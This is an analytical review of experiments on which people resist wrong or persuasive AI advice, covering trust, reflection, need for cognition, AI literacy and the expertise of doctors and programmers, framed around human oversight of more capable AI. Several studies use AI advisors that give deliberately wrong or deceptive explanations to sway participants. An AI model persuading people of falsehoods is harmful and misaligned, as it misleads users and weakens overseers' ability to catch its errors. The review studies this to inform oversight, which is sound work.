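According to *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, people who get a reflection problem right usually report thinking of the tempting wrong answer first. A faulty chatbot that gives that answer is therefore usually offering them one they have already rejected.

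Suppose Ana can solve six out of ten reflection problems and Ben can solve three, and both accept the chatbot's answer whenever they can't solve a problem themselves. With a correct chatbot, both get all ten right. With a faulty one, Ana gets six right and follows the chatbot on the other four, while Ben gets three right and follows it on seven. Ana looks more resistant on every measure, although both always defer when they don't know the answer. Her advantage would disappear on problems that neither can solve. Scalable oversight mostly concerns such problems, so an advantage like Ana's would help little there.

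Shaw and Nave mainly compare correct advice with faulty advice, and this comparison cannot separate skill at solving the problems from resistance to wrong answers. Their data could provide a partial check. If fluid intelligence predicted accuracy as strongly among people who worked alone as among people with a faulty chatbot, skill at the problems might explain the whole result. A cleaner experiment would record people's answers before they saw the advice, or have the chatbot give wrong answers that people were unlikely to think of themselves.

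Differences in effort on the day could also explain part of the relation. A tired or hurried participant will probably do badly on a two-minute test and is also likely to accept the chatbot's answers without checking them. The test score would then predict overreliance even if intelligence made no difference.

### Need for cognition in conversation

Jones and colleagues come closer to measuring resistance itself, because they recorded each participant's answer and confidence before the AI advisor gave its argument. Their trait results come from the first three experiments, which had 671 undergraduates. Depending on the group, the AI was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. In the third experiment, about half of the students saw one-line hints instead of talking with the AI.

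Afterwards, the students completed a questionnaire with ten scales for traits that earlier research had linked to being easily persuaded. Within single experiments, their scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When Jones and colleagues pooled the three experiments, students were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be persuaded for each standard deviation they scored higher on need for cognition. An AI that persuaded 60% of students with an average score would persuade about 56% of those who scored one standard deviation higher.

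If none of the ten scales had any effect and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests were independent. Jones and colleagues corrected for this, which raised the p-value for the link between need for cognition and persuasion from 0.005 to 0.054, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The evidence for a link with confidence was stronger, with a corrected p-value of 0.009. Each standard deviation of need for cognition reduced the shift in confidence towards the AI's answer by 3.6 points. None of the other nine scales was statistically significant after the correction.

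This is the best available evidence that people who enjoy thinking are more likely to resist persuasion by an AI, though resisting is an advantage only when they are right. The analysis controlled for whether the AI was arguing for a true or a false answer, so the result is not due to thought-loving students happening to face more falsehoods. The analysis does not show whether those students resisted falsehoods more than they resisted truths.

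A calculation shows how much this matters. On first and last questions across all four experiments, the AI persuaded people who disagreed with it 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The table applies the 3.9-point effect to those rates in two ways. It first assumes that people resist true and false arguments equally, then that they resist only false ones, by 7.8 points, which gives the same average if half the arguments are false.

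| | Persuaded by true arguments | Persuaded by false arguments | Discernment (d') | Caution (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average need for cognition | 81.0% | 71.0% | 0.32 | −0.72 |
| One standard deviation higher, resisting everything | 77.1% | 67.1% | 0.30 | −0.59 |
| One standard deviation higher, resisting only falsehoods | 81.0% | 63.2% | 0.54 | −0.61 |

If need for cognition makes people resist everything, they become more cautious but only about as discerning as before. If it makes them resist only falsehoods, their discernment rises from 0.32 to 0.54, which would be a worthwhile improvement in an overseer. The published effect fits both possibilities equally well.

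Jones and colleagues suggest that people who dislike effortful thought are less willing to work through an AI's dense arguments. If that explains the effect of need for cognition, people who like thinking should be at least as easy to convince as others when the argument is sound, because they are more likely to follow it to the end. Researchers could test this by checking whether the effect differs between true and false arguments.

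Another weakness is that students answered the questionnaire after the advice sessions, when some had just learned that the AI had talked them into several wrong answers. That experience might lead someone to report enjoying thinking less, in which case being persuaded would lower the score, rather than a low enjoyment of thinking making students easier to persuade. On the other hand, a scale of only three statements gives noisy scores, so the real relation may be stronger than the measured one.

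The apparent effect of need for cognition might also be due to intelligence, which Jones and colleagues did not measure, but intelligence is unlikely to explain all of it. In Shaw and Nave's first study, the correlation between the two traits was 0.19 at most. If they were as weakly related among these students, intelligence would have to lower persuasion by about 20 points per standard deviation to account for the 3.9-point effect of need for cognition (3.9 / 0.19 ≈ 20.5).

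### Reflection and deceptive explanations

Neither of these projects separately measured cognitive reflection, the trait with the best record of predicting who resists false news, but Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. They asked 589 people to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI called the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of the AI's verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a justification written by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. One false headline reported that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it. To justify calling it true, GPT-3 wrote that Musk, a billionaire from the technology industry, had offered to buy the company.

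An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), also describes 610 people who did the same task with trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black. Both groups answered three reflection problems at the end.

The results below are sums of regression coefficients from the 2024 version. The middle column shows how far a wrong verdict moved people's ratings compared with a correct one. The last column shows how much that effect changed with each additional standard deviation of reflection. If reflection protected people, the two columns would have opposite signs, and the numbers in the last column would be fairly large.

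| Statement and feedback | Effect of a wrong verdict | Change per standard deviation of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, verdict only | +0.71 | −0.10 |
| False headline, with explanation | +1.03 | +0.03 |
| True headline, verdict only | −1.01 | +0.07 |
| True headline, with explanation | −1.41 | −0.05 |
| False trivia, verdict only | +1.19 | +0.05 |
| False trivia, with explanation | +1.20 | −0.02 |
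| True trivia, verdict only | −1.38 | −0.09 |
| True trivia, with explanation | −1.65 | +0.03 |

Wrong verdicts moved people by between 0.7 and 1.7 points on a scale four points long. Reflection changed that by at most 0.1 points, in no consistent direction, and none of its effects was statistically significant. There is weak evidence that reflection protects people when the AI gives only a verdict on a headline, but that evidence disappears when the AI adds an explanation.

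The sign of one coefficient behind these sums is uncertain. It is −0.25 in the table of the 2024 version but 0.25 in the text of both versions. If the text is right, then for true headlines, one more standard deviation of reflection would reduce the effect of a wrong verdict with an explanation by a substantial 0.45 points. The coefficient is not statistically significant with either sign.

The test of reflection was also fairly weak. Danry and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and their three-problem test allows only four different scores. For false headlines with a bare verdict, the standard error is large enough that reflection could reduce the AI's influence by up to about a third. The study could therefore have missed a modest benefit, but reflection is unlikely to come close to cancelling the effect of a bare wrong verdict.

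Danry and colleagues suggest that people may defer to anything labeled as AI, or that unfamiliar facts in the explanations may overwhelm them. Another of their results suggests a simpler reason. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict, so people evidently do check, to some extent, whether a reason supports a conclusion. But the Musk explanation passes that check, and the researchers classed it as logically valid. It is wrong because the offer never happened, and someone who hasn't followed the news cannot discover that by thinking harder.

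### Better starting points, similar movement

The findings are easier to reconcile if we separate how much people believe a claim to begin with from how much an AI changes that belief. False-news experiments mostly measure the first, because no advisor pushes participants towards an answer. In Danry and colleagues' data, reflective people gave slightly lower ratings to false trivia even when the AI's verdict was correct, but a wrong verdict changed their ratings about as much as it changed other people's. The 2026 replication on conspiracy and trivia statements found the same pattern for the effect of repeating a statement.

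Shaw and Nave's results don't separate what people would have answered on their own from how far the AI changed their answers. Some of the apparent resistance of intelligent people in their experiments must come from solving the problems themselves, though the pooled effects are large enough that something else may be involved too. Jones and colleagues did measure how far people changed their answers, and found that those with a higher need for cognition changed them slightly less. This may only reflect caution, but two separate research groups have now found effects in the same direction with different tasks. Need for cognition is therefore a slightly better supported predictor of resistance than reflection, whereas in research on false news reflection is the better supported of the two.

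When people can form their own view of a question, a more accurate initial view still helps, because they end up closer to the truth even if the AI moves them just as far. But it does not fully protect them. Shaw and Nave's participants followed a faulty chatbot about 79% of the time, counting only the cases in which they either followed or corrected it. The odds ratio of 0.37 implies that someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence would still follow it about 58% of the time.

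## Are people who trust or understand AI more easily misled?

In several experiments, people who said they trusted AI followed its wrong answers more often than others. But researchers often asked about trust only after the task, when the AI had already influenced people's answers. Understanding AI gives no clear protection, and people with more technical knowledge of it tend to overrate their AI-assisted work slightly more.

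### Trust as a predictor

In Shaw and Nave's pooled data, trust in AI was a better predictor than fluid intelligence or need for cognition of how much people's accuracy depended on whether the chatbot was correct. For someone with average trust, the odds of answering correctly were 16 times as high with a correct chatbot as with a faulty one. That ratio rose by a factor of 2.81 for each standard deviation of trust (95% confidence interval 2.36 to 3.34), to about 45 for someone one standard deviation above average. In the earlier example, where everyone gets 80% right with a correct chatbot and the average person gets 20% right with a faulty one, the more trusting person would get 8% right with the faulty one.

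The table compares trust with fluid intelligence. The last column gives the odds ratio for scoring one standard deviation lower on the intelligence test, so a number above 1 means more reliance on the chatbot in both columns.

| Outcome | More trust | Less fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| First study: opening the chat | 1.64 | 1.43 (not significant) |
| First study: following faulty advice after opening the chat | 3.47 | 4.35 |
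| Second study: following any advice after opening the chat | 2.51 | 0.92 (not significant) |
| All studies: gap between correct and faulty advice | 2.81 | 1.45 |
| All studies: following a faulty chatbot rather than correcting it | 4.36 | 2.70 |

Trust predicted who followed faulty advice more consistently than intelligence did. In the first study, low intelligence raised the odds of following it slightly more than trust did, but the estimates are too imprecise to rank the two. In the second study, trust again predicted following the advice, but intelligence and need for cognition did not.

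The second study counted right and wrong advice together, so trusting people may just accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. That would help them if the chatbot were more accurate.

Danry and colleagues report that trust strengthened the effect of wrong verdicts on headlines when the AI gave no explanation. They report no significant effect of trust when the AI did explain its verdict, but the coefficients behind that finding measure how much an explanation adds to the effect of trust. A value near zero therefore means that trust mattered about as much with an explanation as without one.

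When the coefficients are added up, one standard deviation of trust increased the effect of a wrong verdict on false headlines by 0.38 points without an explanation and 0.37 with one. For true headlines, the increases were 0.26 and 0.38 points. Reflection changed the effect for false headlines by no more than 0.1 points on the same scale, so trust predicted much better who would be misled by them. The comparison is unclear for true headlines with an explanation because the sign of one reflection coefficient is uncertain.

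### Did the trust come first?

Both research groups measured trust after the task. Someone who followed the chatbot without noticing its errors would probably finish with a good opinion of it, while someone who solved a problem alone and saw the chatbot get it wrong would have a reason to rate it lower. In both cases, the trust score would be a result of what happened during the task, even if it seemed to predict the person's behavior.

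There is some evidence that using a chatbot improves people's opinion of it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. Before the task, they thought on average that ChatGPT reasoned better than 70% of other AI systems. Afterwards, their average estimate was 76%, although the task gave them no feedback. They also raised their estimate of how many of the 20 problems ChatGPT would solve alone from 16.5 to 17.7, but its true average was 13.65. This second rise is less certain because the answers varied so widely that a few people must have entered impossible numbers above 20.

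A better design measures trust before the behavior it is supposed to predict. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) ran the usual advice experiment with 30 questions per person and a simulated AI that stated its confidence. After each question, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Srinivasan and Thomason compared each rating with what the person did on the next question, counting only cases where the AI disagreed with the person's first answer.

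Sixty participants answered school science questions, and 20 doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. In both tasks, people switched to the AI's answer more often after reporting high trust. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

Reverse causation is less of a problem here, but the study has other weaknesses. The correlations between trust and switching, from 0.80 to 0.95, look very strong because they were calculated from averages for each trust level. Averaging removes most of the noise in individual decisions, so trust would predict a single decision much less well. Srinivasan and Thomason also pooled everyone's answers, so it is unclear whether people who trust AI more rely on it more, or whether the same person relies on it more when their trust is higher.

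### Why a questionnaire can miss reliance

General questions about trust have been worse at predicting who relies on AI. *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2025) cites three earlier papers in which questionnaires about trust in AI did not predict reliance on it.

One reason is that trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* describes trust as a broad impression of a system, whereas people decide whether to rely on it case by case. Someone with a low opinion of AI may still use its answer because it is quick or because asking a colleague would be embarrassing. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) criticized AI for inventing facts, reasoning shallowly and being weak at mathematics, yet relied on it heavily, partly for social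 reasons. Some researchers infer trust from how often people follow the AI instead of using questionnaires. Their studies cannot be evidence that trust leads to reliance, because they define one by the other.

Narrower questions about trust seem to predict reliance better. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), participants decided whether to approve an expert's opinion, talked with an AI and then decided again. Of the kinds of trust measured, only trust in the AI's competence predicted reliance on the AI, and the result was barely significant (p = 0.04). Srinivasan and Thomason's ratings were also narrow, since they concerned one AI on one task and were given only one question earlier.

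A trust questionnaire may also partly measure a general readiness to believe things. Lee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, gave 238 people made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly from an AI, from astrology and from a personality test. Each standard deviation of positive attitudes to AI raised the perceived validity of the AI's predictions by about 0.35 points on a seven-point scale, and each standard deviation of belief in the paranormal raised it by about 0.40. The analysis adjusted each effect for the other, so attitudes to AI had an effect beyond that of paranormal belief.

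Swaroop and colleagues suspect that overreliance depends on the task, the form of the advice and how the person feels that day, rather than being a stable trait. They asked 147 people to solve logic puzzles under time pressure and occasionally gave them deliberately wrong advice. Responses to two of these test questions sorted people into a more and a less overreliant half with 92% accuracy, and adding personality scores did not improve the prediction. That accuracy is probably inflated, because the researchers defined the two halves by behavior in the same part of the session, but it is still much higher than any trust questionnaire has achieved.

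### People who know about AI

Fernandes and colleagues measured AI literacy with a 31-item questionnaire covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use of AI. On average, their participants solved 13.0 of 20 problems and thought they had solved 16.5. Participants with more technical understanding overestimated their scores more (correlation 0.21), by about 0.8 problems for each standard deviation of technical understanding, and did not solve more problems. Critical appraisal and practical use were not significantly related to overestimation.

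The finding is modest and relies on people's ratings of their own knowledge. People who overrate their knowledge of AI may also overrate their test scores, in which case real knowledge would not be the cause. But if that were the whole explanation, self-rated skill at appraising or using AI should correlate with overestimation about as strongly, and those correlations were only 0.10 and 0.05.

AI also probably doesn't make overconfidence worse in general. In a second experiment with 452 people, Fernandes and colleagues offered money for accurate self-assessment and included a group without AI. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 problems, and people without it by 3.9. ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount.

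However, they had lost one way of correcting themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice's essay normally looks like a novice's work, but with AI it can look like an expert's, so people can no longer judge their own ability by the quality of what they produce. People also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), they expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, and it slowed them down on the simple versions of the tasks.

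AI literacy does not seem to make people more reluctant to follow AI. In *Personalized to Persuade*, people with higher AI literacy relied on the AI more (standardized effect 0.18), but this does not show that they accepted more bad advice. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that familiarity with AI affected belief in its made-up predictions.

### Knowing how models work and where they fail

These results are less surprising given what AI literacy questionnaires measure. The one in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) has eight items, mostly about recognizing, choosing and using AI products, and only one is about familiarity with the limitations of generative AI. Someone who uses chatbots daily but never checks their output could score well.

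Technical knowledge can also leave people unsure which claims to doubt. Someone may know that a language model produces text by predicting likely next words, and may conclude that it sometimes invents things. That does not tell them whether to doubt a particular dosage or court case in its answer. For that, they need to know which kinds of claims the model gets wrong, and how often.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people played the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, they rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did, with the largest difference in understanding data (5.5 compared with 4.4). But they were hardly more confident than the control group that they could recognize persuasion by AI (5.5 compared with 5.4). These self-ratings don't show whether the lesson changed anyone's behavior.

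Published accuracy figures don't help much either. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) raises the question of what a score of 85% on a standard benchmark means to an everyday user, and suggests teaching people with reports on how a model is likely to behave. An overseer would need such a report for the specific task, because a model that does well on exam questions may still be poor at reading contracts.

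### What people learn from seeing an error

Seeing a model fail might teach people where to be careful, but there is little direct evidence for this. In a master's thesis, *The Impact of ChatGPT on Reliance on AI Advice*, Kaur (2023) reports that people who saw ChatGPT make a mistake trusted it less and checked its information better afterwards. Participants still found it easier to spot another person's mistakes than ChatGPT's. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who learned after each problem whether they were right also overrode the faulty chatbot more often. But they earned bonuses for correct answers too, so the feedback alone may not explain the improvement.

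People can also become too distrustful of AI. When the doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study had low trust in the AI, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Rejecting a correct diagnosis can harm a patient as much as accepting a wrong one.

We can roughly separate caution from discernment by treating the 40% as the rejection rate for correct diagnoses at high trust and the 8% as the acceptance rate for wrong ones at low trust, although both figures also include cases of moderate trust.

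| Doctors' trust in the AI | Correct diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Discernment (d') | Caution (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 26% | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Low | 32% | 8% | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Low trust made the doctors much more cautious but hardly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. An overseer who has just seen the AI fail may therefore catch more errors for a while, but also reject many more correct answers.

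### How much trust is right?

According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), the signs of good judgment are trust that changes with evidence about the system and actions that suit the risk, not a high or low trust score. For a model of known accuracy, the right amount of reliance can be calculated.

Let a be the chance that the AI is right and q the chance that the person is right alone. Suppose they disagree on a question with two options, and their mistakes are independent. Then:

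odds that the AI is right = [a / (1 − a)] / [q / (1 − q)]

The person should switch when these odds are above 1, which happens whenever a is greater than q. In Srinivasan and Thomason's study, the better of the two simulated AIs was right 71% of the time, and its errors were random, so assuming independence is reasonable. People answering the science questions were right 67% of the time alone. The odds were 1.2 in the AI's favor, meaning it was right in about 55% of disagreements, so these people should have leaned slightly toward its answers. The doctors were right 74% of the time alone. They had four options, so both sides could be wrong, but when one side was right, it was slightly more likely to be the doctor. With the same AI accuracy, doctors should therefore have leaned slightly toward their own answers.

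The AI's stated confidence was a better guide than its average accuracy. In this version of the experiment, this confidence matched the AI's actual chance of being right. When the AI was 90% confident, it would have been right in about 82% of its disagreements with a typical person answering the science questions. At 55% confidence, it would have been right in about 38%.

Believing that an AI is right 71% of the time is also different from following it 71% of the time. If an AI is right on 71% of two-option questions, someone with no opinion of their own would be right on 71% of them by always following it. If they instead followed it on a random 71% of the questions and chose the other option on the rest, they would be right on only about 59% (0.71² + 0.29² ≈ 0.59). People can also overrate an AI and still rely on it too little. In Fernandes and colleagues' first experiment, participants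 thought ChatGPT was much better than it was, yet on average they would have scored slightly higher by copying all its answers.

An overseer must also consider how much harm each kind of mistake does. If approving a wrong answer does k times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, an overseer who cannot check an answer should approve it only when its chance of being correct is above k / (k + 1). When k is 4, that threshold is 80%.

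An AI that is right 95% of the time overall might be right 99% of the time on nine-tenths of its cases and only 60% of the time on the rest. About four of every five errors would then come from that last tenth, where the overseer should check or reject the answers. Someone who knew only the overall figure would approve those answers too, because 95% seems high enough.

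## Does knowing the subject protect people?

Knowing the subject protects people from some wrong AI answers, but doctors and programmers still accept many of them in their own fields. To oversee a more capable AI, experts would need to spot flawed arguments when they don't already know the answer, and there is little evidence that they can.

### Knowing the answer and checking the reasoning

Suppose a chatbot miscalculates a child's dose of a drug. A pharmacist who remembers the right dose can reject the answer without reading the explanation, and one who has never dispensed the drug may still notice that the chatbot used an adult's weight.

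Remembering the right answer and checking the one given can both help a pharmacist catch a mistake. Only checking helps with a question nobody has settled, because there is no answer to remember. For example, a mathematician can go through a proposed proof of an unproved conjecture and find a step that doesn't follow.

Let r be the chance that an expert remembers the right answer and sticks to it, and s the chance that the expert spots the flaw when memory doesn't help. Then:

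chance of rejecting a wrong answer = r + (1 − r)s

An expert who rejects 65% of the wrong answers in a test may reject only 30% on unsettled questions. This would happen if the expert remembered the correct answers to half the test questions, and so rejected every wrong answer to those, but rejected only 30% of the wrong answers to the rest. Researchers need questions with known answers to score a test, so a professional's score usually includes some help from memory.

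### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan. Forty-four doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors put the right diagnosis first 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the doctors whose suggestions were sound.

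The average over all six cases understates the drop on the three with wrong suggestions. If the cases were equally hard and both groups did equally well on the three with sound suggestions, the misled doctors got about 62% of the other three right (2 × 76.1 − 90.5 ≈ 62). That is a loss of nearly 29 points, despite their medical knowledge and training in AI. But the trial had no group without AI, so the loss includes both the harm from wrong suggestions and the missing help from right ones.

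*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that an AI made by itself. The participants were 46 doctors working in dermatology, 20 of whom had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. The doctors judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

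In 48 decisions, the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. The doctors kept their right answer in 31 of these (65%). When the doctors were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to CORA's answer 64% of the time. These rates give a discernment score (d') of 0.74 and a caution score (c) of about zero. Although modest for specialists, this d' is higher than the 0.43 calculated earlier from Berger and colleagues' pooled data, which also covered only disagreements.

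Much depended on the citations.

| Doctor's judgment of the citations | Right advice adopted | Right answer given up for wrong advice | Discernment (d') | Caution (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 65% (15 of 23) | 0.34 | −0.56 |
| None supports it | 34% (17 of 50) | 8% (2 of 25) | 0.99 | 0.91 |

Doctors who thought a passage supported CORA's answer abandoned a correct answer about eight times as often as doctors who saw no support. A passage can concern the right disease or drug without containing evidence for the claim, and the doctors did not reliably notice when that evidence was missing. However, the numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not vary the citations at random. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already convinced them.

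The counts are also a discouraging sign about how well doctors can check an AI's answers. Doctors started with a wrong answer 215 times and corrected 110 of them, all in cases where CORA was right. In the 44 cases where the doctor's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, no doctor ended up with the right answer, though some may have doubted CORA's.

Doctors also did badly on a task where they could not rely on medical knowledge. Digital Health Insights reports on experiments in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well a treatment would work for them. The doctors saw results that contradicted the AI but missed its error, even in a version where the treatment did nothing for anyone. They did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study by the same researchers. The doctors had to learn from the results how the patients responded, and their training seems to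 have been little help with that.

### Senior and junior staff

Experience made a large difference in a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

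| Radiologists | Mammograms rated correctly with right suggestions | With wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than the others and did just as well as the others when the suggestion was right, so they were more discerning, not just more cautious. But they still read fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestions were categories with no supporting argument, so the study does not show how well experience protects against a persuasive explanation.

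Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested explanations from a language model. They asked 623 lay people whether photographs showed a skin cancer or a harmless mole. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.6 points when the AI gave only its verdict and confidence, and by 21.1 points when it also gave a written explanation. In a harder task, 153 primary care doctors named a skin disease from a photograph, and wrong advice barely changed their accuracy.

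Xu suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that an expert can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* quotes Xu as saying that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training.

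This explanation may be right in general, but it fits the experiment poorly. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Their accuracy therefore could not fall much, and the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong too.

A fairer comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037).

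But the "deferential" label partly measures knowledge. The AI was wrong on two or three of each person's 12 cases. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 69% to 78% chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and so would usually be labeled deferential. The students may simply have known less dermatology. The same problem affects the study's finding that the most deferential people were the least accurate without AI.

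*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, similarly reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than their seniors do, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. But experience can also make people reject good advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis.

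### Programmers checking code

Programming is a better test of checking, because programmers can't remember the right answer to a question about code they have never seen. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions written by AI. An assertion is a line stating something that should always be true at that point in a program, for example that a sorted list is as long as the original.

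The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. If each judgment was a simple yes or no, they accepted 51% of the incorrect assertions. Their d' was then 0.62, the same as for the people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot, most of whom had no special training for the task. The tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but knowing how to program did not make these people good at spotting errors in AI-written assertions. Poor explanations reduced the odds of an accurate judgment by about 42% and made the programmers more confident.

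More specific experience might help. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), access to a language model clearly helped novices fix bugs, while experienced programmers did slightly better without it. The researchers suspect that people with long practice in one programming language learn to tell good suggestions from bad ones. If so, an employer should look for experience with the kind of work the AI produces, since general seniority may not be enough.

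### Self-rated expertise

People's ratings of their own knowledge poorly predict who will resist an AI's persuasion. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, where an AI advisor tried to talk people into an assigned answer, participants rated their expertise in physics, logic and probability. Those who rated themselves higher were more confident in their first answers and more often right, but they were not significantly better at resisting the AI (p = 0.40 across the three subjects). In probability, those with higher self-ratings were slightly easier to persuade (p = 0.036), though with several tests this could be chance.

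This result is weak evidence about real experts. Most of the participants were students, and only 3% of the ratings were "Advanced". The ratings were also only weakly related to knowledge, since each extra point multiplied the odds of a right first answer by about 1.07. For someone who would otherwise be right half the time, an extra point adds less than 2 percentage points. Such a small difference in knowledge could hardly have produced a large difference in resistance.

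Confidence in a particular answer was more informative. Among people whose first answer was right, the researchers' model predicts that an AI would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident, so firm knowledge does seem to help. But 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so an overseer who holds firmly to every confident belief will also reject good corrections.

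*Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) shows how hard it is to tell gullibility from a willingness to learn. The study had people discuss their most strongly held financial misconception with a chatbot that tried to correct it. People with below-average financial sophistication changed their belief by about 23 points more than others, on a scale from −100 to 100, after adjusting for how strongly they had held it. They also considered the chatbot more credible, which explained part of the difference.

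The chatbot was correcting errors, so the people who changed their beliefs most gained most. Their openness would be a weakness if the chatbot were wrong, but the study did not test that. In another of its experiments, 27.6% of people believed the misconception more strongly after talking to a chatbot that discussed it without trying to correct it, compared with 10.8% of those who did an unrelated task. Ross and colleagues found that the underlying model sometimes agreed with the misconceptions. They did not report whether less sophisticated people were more affected.

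### What skilled outsiders can find out

Time and research may not make up for an overseer's lack of subject knowledge. David Rein and colleagues tested this in 2023 while writing GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% of the questions right. Skilled people from other fields got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could use the web, but not AI assistants.

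Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. The outsiders scored only 9 points above that, while the experts scored 40 above it. The gap between them is probably larger than in ordinary work, because the researchers paid question writers bonuses for questions that experts could answer and outsiders couldn't. The outsiders' score suggests that searching the web is a weak substitute for expertise on very technical questions. It doesn't show how well they could have judged a finished answer, because they had to find answers themselves, without an AI's argument to check or an opposing AI to point out its flaws.

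GPQA is now mainly of historical interest as a comparison between people and AI. In September 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored experts with doctorates on a selection of the questions.

### When the model outperforms the expert

An expert who resists wrong advice fairly well can still make a good model's results worse. Chanda and colleagues published counts that make it possible to compare what the doctors did with what they could have done.

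| Way of answering | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 70.8% |
| Doctors after seeing CORA's answer | 82.6% |
| Copying CORA every time | 87.5% |
| Choosing the right answer whenever the doctor or CORA had it | 94.0% |

CORA helped the doctors considerably, but they would have done even better by copying its answers. When either the doctor or CORA was right, but not both, the doctors rejected 31 of CORA's wrong answers and 61 of its right ones. The last row of the table shows that the doctors still had knowledge that CORA lacked, but they had trouble recognizing when their own answer was better.

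Let H and F again be the shares of right and wrong advice accepted, but only in such disagreements. Overriding the AI then does more good than harm only if:

odds that the AI is right < (1 − F) / (1 − H)

For these doctors, the right-hand side is 0.65 / 0.36, or about 1.8. The actual odds were 171 to 48, or about 3.6, so their overrides did more harm than good. If a better model were right in 19 of every 20 such disagreements, an expert who still rejected 65% of its wrong answers would have to reject less than about 3% of its right ones for the overrides to do more good than harm. That requires a d' of about 2.2, three times the doctors' d'.

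Other medical research has found a similar pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning in one randomized trial, although GPT-4 did well alone. In later trials, AI improved doctors' performance, but doctors using it did not clearly beat the AI alone. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) covers an opinion essay arguing that doctors' corrections may soon make results worse. The technology investor Vinod Khosla, who has an interest in that conclusion, co-wrote the essay.

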